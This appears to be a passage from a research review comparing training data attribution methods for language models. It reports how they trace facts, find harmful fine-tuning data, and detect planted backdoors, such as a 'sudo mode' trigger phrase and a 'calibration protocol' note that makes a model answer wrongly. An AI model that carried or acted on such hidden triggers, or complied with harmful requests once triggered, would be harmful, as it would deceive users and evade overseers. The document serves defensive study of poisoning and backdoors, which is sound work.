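In the same test on FTRACE with Llama-3.1-8B, LESS had a recall of 0.036, against 0.370 for RepSim and 0.866 for BM25. But deleting LESS's top ten examples did the most harm. The retrained model got 29.3% of the facts right, compared with 40.0% after deleting RepSim's top ten and 39.3% after deleting BM25's.

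Jiao and colleagues read this as a sign that LESS finds influential examples even when they don't state the fact. That could be right, but LESS may also have picked examples that taught the model how to do the task in general, such as how to fill in a blank. Deleting those would hurt the model's answers on every fact, so checking its accuracy on unrelated facts would show whether that happened.

### Training on what the method found

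Retraining a large model for every comparison takes a lot of compute. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used a test that avoids this, called the tail-patch score. They trained the finished model for one more step on the training examples that a method ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of the test answer rose.

Li and colleagues ran this on OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and the top eight examples for each of 1,000 prompts. The test answers were the model's own responses. Most of the prompts were tasks such as mathematics or coding, so the results are only indirect evidence about tracing facts. They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each method's top example was to the prompt. LoGRA and LoRIF are influence functions that use compressed gradients.

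| Method | Relevance of the top example | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| Grad-Dot | not reported | 0.411 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

RepSim's examples looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect. This is the clearest case so far of text that resembles the prompt but has little effect on the answer.

However, the tail-patch test favors gradient methods, because it measures the effect of one small training step, which is what Grad-Dot estimates. Li and colleagues suspect that this is why RepSim is an exception to the pattern in other methods, whose tail-patch scores rise and fall with their retraining results. The test also measures how an example would change the finished model, and an example that taught the model a lot early in training might barely change it now.

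RepSim did no better when Li and colleagues retrained a smaller model, GPT2-small, on 100 random halves of its training data. They added up each method's scores for the examples in each half and checked whether the totals predicted how well the retrained models did on the test texts. The rank correlation was 0.01 for RepSim, 0.06 for Grad-Dot and 0.31 for LoGRA. But this measure depends on the scores of all 232,585 training examples, and someone tracing a fact reads only the first few results. RepSim's top results could be useful even if the rest of its ranking is close to noise.

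## Does it find harmful, poisoned or useful examples in fine-tuning data?

RepSim finds harmful fine-tuning data almost perfectly when the rest of the dataset looks nothing like it, but does much worse when harmless examples contain similar requests. It selects useful training data about as well as gradient similarity does, with roughly half the compute.

### Harmful examples and backdoors

Much of RepSim's reputation for finding such examples comes from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Li, Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *LoRIF*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The training data mixed 20 harmful requests, each with an answer that complied, into up to 230 ordinary examples. The share of other harmful requests that Llama-2 complied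 with rose from 0.24% to about 90%. It was only 0.48% after fine-tuning on ordinary examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group caused the rise.

For each harmful answer, the researchers checked whether a method's top-ranked training example was one of the 20 harmful ones. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, RepSim ranked one first for 97.7% of answers on Llama-2 and 96.0% on Mistral. The best influence method did so for 7.3% and 21.2%. For an answer explaining how to commit insider trading, RepSim returned a request for steps to steal someone's identity. DataInf, which approximates the influence function, returned three ways to recycle paper, and LiSSA, another approximation, returned an explanation of linear regression.

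Picking at random would be right 8% of the time, so 7.3% is about chance. LiSSA and Grad-Dot were right less than 0.5% of the time on Llama-2, which means they consistently ranked harmless examples above harmful ones. That looks like the large-gradient problem from the image experiments.

RepSim was weaker on coverage, the share of the 20 harmful examples that ranked in its top 20. Coverage was 51.3% on Llama-2 and only 16.1%, or about three examples, on Mistral. That may be enough for someone who wants one likely source of a bad answer, but someone cleaning the dataset would miss about half of the harmful examples on Llama-2 and most of them on Mistral.

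The researchers also planted backdoors by adding phrases such as "sudo mode" to the end of harmful requests and training the models to comply only when a phrase was present. With five phrases in use, RepSim's top match had the same phrase as the test prompt 100% of the time on Llama-2, compared with 42.6% for the best influence method. RepSim's coverage was 91.3%. However, the task suits RepSim. It used the last token's vector, and if the encoded text was just the prompt, that token was part of the phrase.

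### Why the gradient methods failed

Li and colleagues blame the influence functions' failure partly on the Hessian. To keep its inverse stable, researchers add a small number λ to its diagonal. Expanding the inverse as a series gives

(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ I/λ − H/λ²

If the first term dominates, the influence function is Grad-Dot times a constant. LiSSA and Grad-Dot did score almost the same, including 21.2% each on Mistral. But the expansion needs H to be small compared with λ, and the paper argues that H has low rank, meaning the loss curves in only a few directions. The gradients could lie in those same directions.

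The paper's second explanation is that influence functions assume fine-tuning has converged, and it may not have. RepSim's accuracy stayed high across checkpoints, while the influence methods' accuracy was poor and unstable.

They think the most fundamental explanation is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning data moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This argument is weaker than it looks because the influence function depends on the direction of the movement as well as its distance.

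The comparison itself also has two problems. It counted any example from the right category as correct, which favors similarity for the same reasons as the class tests on images, and none of its gradient methods used cosine similarity. The same researchers later tested one that did in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), hiding 250 harmful examples in a training set of 5,000. On Llama-2, only 3.5% of plain TracIn's top ten were harmful. Normalizing the gradients raised this to 63.5%, and LESS, which uses cosine similarity, reached 90.4%. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from gradient length, which the researchers found was greater for short answers. On a backdoor task, however, LESS reached only 12.1%, where chance was 5%.

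The 2024 paper did include one test that involved training. The researchers fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method ranked highest for a set of validation questions. RepSim's examples produced better models on two tasks, labeling emotions and transforming sentences, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This is better evidence that RepSim's choices were useful. But a method that keeps returning the same large-gradient examples would produce a small, repetitive training set, which may explain part of the gap.

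### Safe refusals

Jiao and colleagues included gradient cosines and a harder kind of harmless example in DATE-LM's toxicity task. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones, drawing the unsafe ones from ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench, one source at a time. They scored each training example by its average similarity to 10 or 30 other unsafe examples.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one and below 0.01 here if the ranking is random. For the last column, the training data also contained 66 to 121 conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses.

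| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

RepSim was nearly perfect on the largest model, but its average fell when the refusals were added to the data. The gradient methods' averages also fell, from a lower starting point. On XSTest-response, LESS (0.744) and Grad-Cos (0.703) overtook RepSim (0.638) after the refusals were added. Developers often add refusals to make a model safer, so a filter that removes them could do harm.

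The results for WildGuard, a language model fine-tuned to recognize unsafe text, hardly changed. It is the better tool for finding openly unsafe text. But it doesn't use the model under investigation, so it would be little help if the bad behavior came from data that looks harmless.

All these scores come from tests that used unsafe examples from the datasets as test inputs. Someone investigating a real incident would start from the model's own reply. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia's unsafe replies instead, LESS's score on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002, and the other gradient methods did just as badly. They ran this check only on gradient methods, so RepSim might have the same problem.

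Using the data without refusals, they also deleted the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. The table shows how often the retrained Llama-3.1-8B gave answers that GPT-4o rated maximally unsafe.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| RepSim's top 30 deleted | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
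| WildGuard's top 30 deleted | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| LESS's top 30 deleted | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| No unsafe examples at all | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS left fewer unsafe answers than RepSim on all three datasets and on both smaller models, although RepSim ranked the ToxicChat examples far better (0.989 against 0.499). Fact tracing showed the same mismatch between ranking and effect.

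The individual gaps are not reliable, however. Each figure averages five rounds of answers, apparently from a single retrained model. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 prompts, or 10 for XSTest-response. If so, the ToxicChat gap between LESS and RepSim is ten answers out of 150. On JailbreakBench, deleting the 30 training examples RepSim ranked highest, presumably nearly all unsafe, made the model *less* safe than deleting nothing, probably because of noise from retraining. The best evidence for LESS is that it came out ahead in all nine comparisons.

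### Choosing data to train on

Data selection means choosing examples that would help a model if it trained on them. For this, RepSim doesn't need to identify which examples affected the model in the past, and researchers can test its choices directly by training on them.

In a pretraining experiment, Jiao and colleagues used each method to pick about 100,000 documents from a million web pages, continued training a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on them, and averaged its scores on seven standard tests. The average was 47.54 with RepSim, 47.56 with Grad-Cos and 46.73 with random selection. Selecting documents with RepSim and training on them took 4.3 times as much compute as training on random documents, and doing the same with Grad-Cos took 11 times as much.

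BM25 scored 47.49 with almost no extra computation. Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by up to 0.1, so RepSim, Grad-Cos and BM25 were effectively tied. A classifier that rates how educational a page is did slightly better, at 47.73. For every method except random selection, the researchers also added some randomness to the rankings to make the selection more varied. They tuned the amount for each method, and a poor setting could make a method worse than random selection.

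Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples, chosen to suit one target test. The targets were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks).

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (range of three runs) | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
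| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

RDS+, the variant that averages over all tokens, did best on MMLU and BBH. Ordinary RepSim was barely distinguishable from random selection, and no method clearly helped on GSM8K. Grad-Cos scored below the random average on all three tests despite using the most compute. However, these gradient methods used one checkpoint, while the original LESS used three.

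### Which answer is the score explaining?

If RepSim encodes only the prompt, it ranks the training examples the same way whichever answer needs explaining. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (September 2026), which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, measured how much this hurts attribution. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions with a backdoor that worked only in one context. When a prompt included a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, the training answer was wrong if the prompt was labeled "Review Set" and right if it was labeled "Practice Set". The training data had 500 poisoned examples, 500 harmless examples with the note, and 4,000 without it.

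The test prompt and the answer to be explained both varied. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the poisoned examples; random ranking would score about 0.1. This version of TracIn uses the gradient of the model's raw score for the chosen answer instead of the gradient of the loss.

| Method | Trigger, wrong answer | Trigger, right answer | No trigger, wrong answer | No trigger, right answer |
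|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| TracIn | 0.872 | 0.061 | 0.308 | 0.165 |

RepSim's scores depended on the trigger but not on the answer. TracIn, by contrast, ranked the poisoned examples near the top for the wrong answer to a triggered prompt and near the bottom for the right answer. This makes sense because the poisoned examples had pushed the model away from the right answer.

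RepSim also ranked harmless look-alikes of the poison highly. These examples, which contained the note, made up 21.2% of its top 500, about twice the share that random selection would give. Deleting TracIn's top 500 and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost as low as deleting all the poison did. Deleting RepSim's top 500 cut it to 56.8% on average over three runs. The wide spread (±41.1 points) is consistent with two runs with no effect and one in which the backdoor nearly disappeared.

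Even so, RepSim did far better than LESS or TRAK on Qwen, and on Llama-3.1-8B it beat every other method, scoring 0.626 against 0.464 for this version of TracIn. The backdoor was weaker on Llama, but prompt similarity can still find a trigger because the trigger is part of the prompt.

Prompt similarity can't identify bad training examples if only their answers are bad. In a test that put wrong answers into 500 of 5,000 training examples and left the prompts unchanged, RepSim scored 0.100, exactly chance. The capital-city example with Canberra and Sydney shows the same problem.

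### Adding what is missing

The same researchers then added two factors that RepSim leaves out. One is for how the training example's loss depends on the model's outputs, which corresponds to the residual in the last-layer formula, and the other is for the answer they wanted to explain. With both factors, the score for finding wrong answers rose from 0.100 to as much as 0.984, but with either factor alone it fell to 0.052 in the same layers. Even with both factors, the final layer reached only 0.557. For examples with the right answer but an explanation from another question, the two factors raised the score from 0.102 to at most 0.509.

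RepT, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, also combines a representation with a gradient. It joins the hidden representation at the last token of the prompt to the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. That gradient gives the direction in which the representation would have to move to make the response more likely. RepT compares the combined vectors by cosine similarity.

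On the 250 harmful examples, RepT's area under the precision-recall curve was at least 0.997 on three models, while LESS scored between 0.591 and 0.728. The main comparison left out RepSim. In a separate test on the harmful data, the combined vector beat the representation alone, but this is an easy test because RepSim already does well on harmful data without look-alikes.

RepT also did well at tracing false facts, such as answers that replaced silver with sodium. But the false examples were all about silver and the other training data was general instructions, so RepT might have found them just by matching topics. Its speed is more impressive. On a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140.

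*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* presents AirRep, which trains the representation itself to predict influence. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on each of 10,000 random subsets of data and recorded its loss on other examples. They then trained a text encoder so that its similarity scores would rank the subsets by their actual effect on that loss. AirRep also gives more weight to the training examples most similar to the test input, because most of the others contribute only noise.

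AirRep was tested by retraining on 100 new subsets of each of four datasets and comparing the predicted and actual losses. On a scale where 100 is a perfect rank correlation, AirRep averaged 26.23, LoGra 18.45 and last-layer RepSim 3.86. Not all of AirRep's large gain over RepSim came from training, because the off-the-shelf encoder it started from, GTE-Small, already scored 7.65. Training the encoder raised this to 19.82, and the weighting raised it to 26.23.

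AirRep takes a lot of compute to train but little per example afterward. The researchers estimated that a version trained on less data would use less total compute than LoGra after about 475,000 examples. An encoder trained on results from a model with 0.5 billion parameters also worked on models of up to 7 billion. AirRep did slightly worse than GTE-Small at matching safe examples with safe ones and unsafe with unsafe (87.2% against 90.6%), which the researchers attributed to a lack of harmful content in AirRep's training data.

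In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) score training data by its influence on a direction inside the model that stands for a concept, rather than on a single test example, which can lead a method to match wording instead of meaning. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden representations. They show that scoring training data with a probe is a first-order approximation of the full method and is more than ten times faster. Both versions performed about as well as ordinary influence functions in tests on real post-training data and on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly much more widely. In several of the experiments above, matching influence functions would be easier than beating RepSim.
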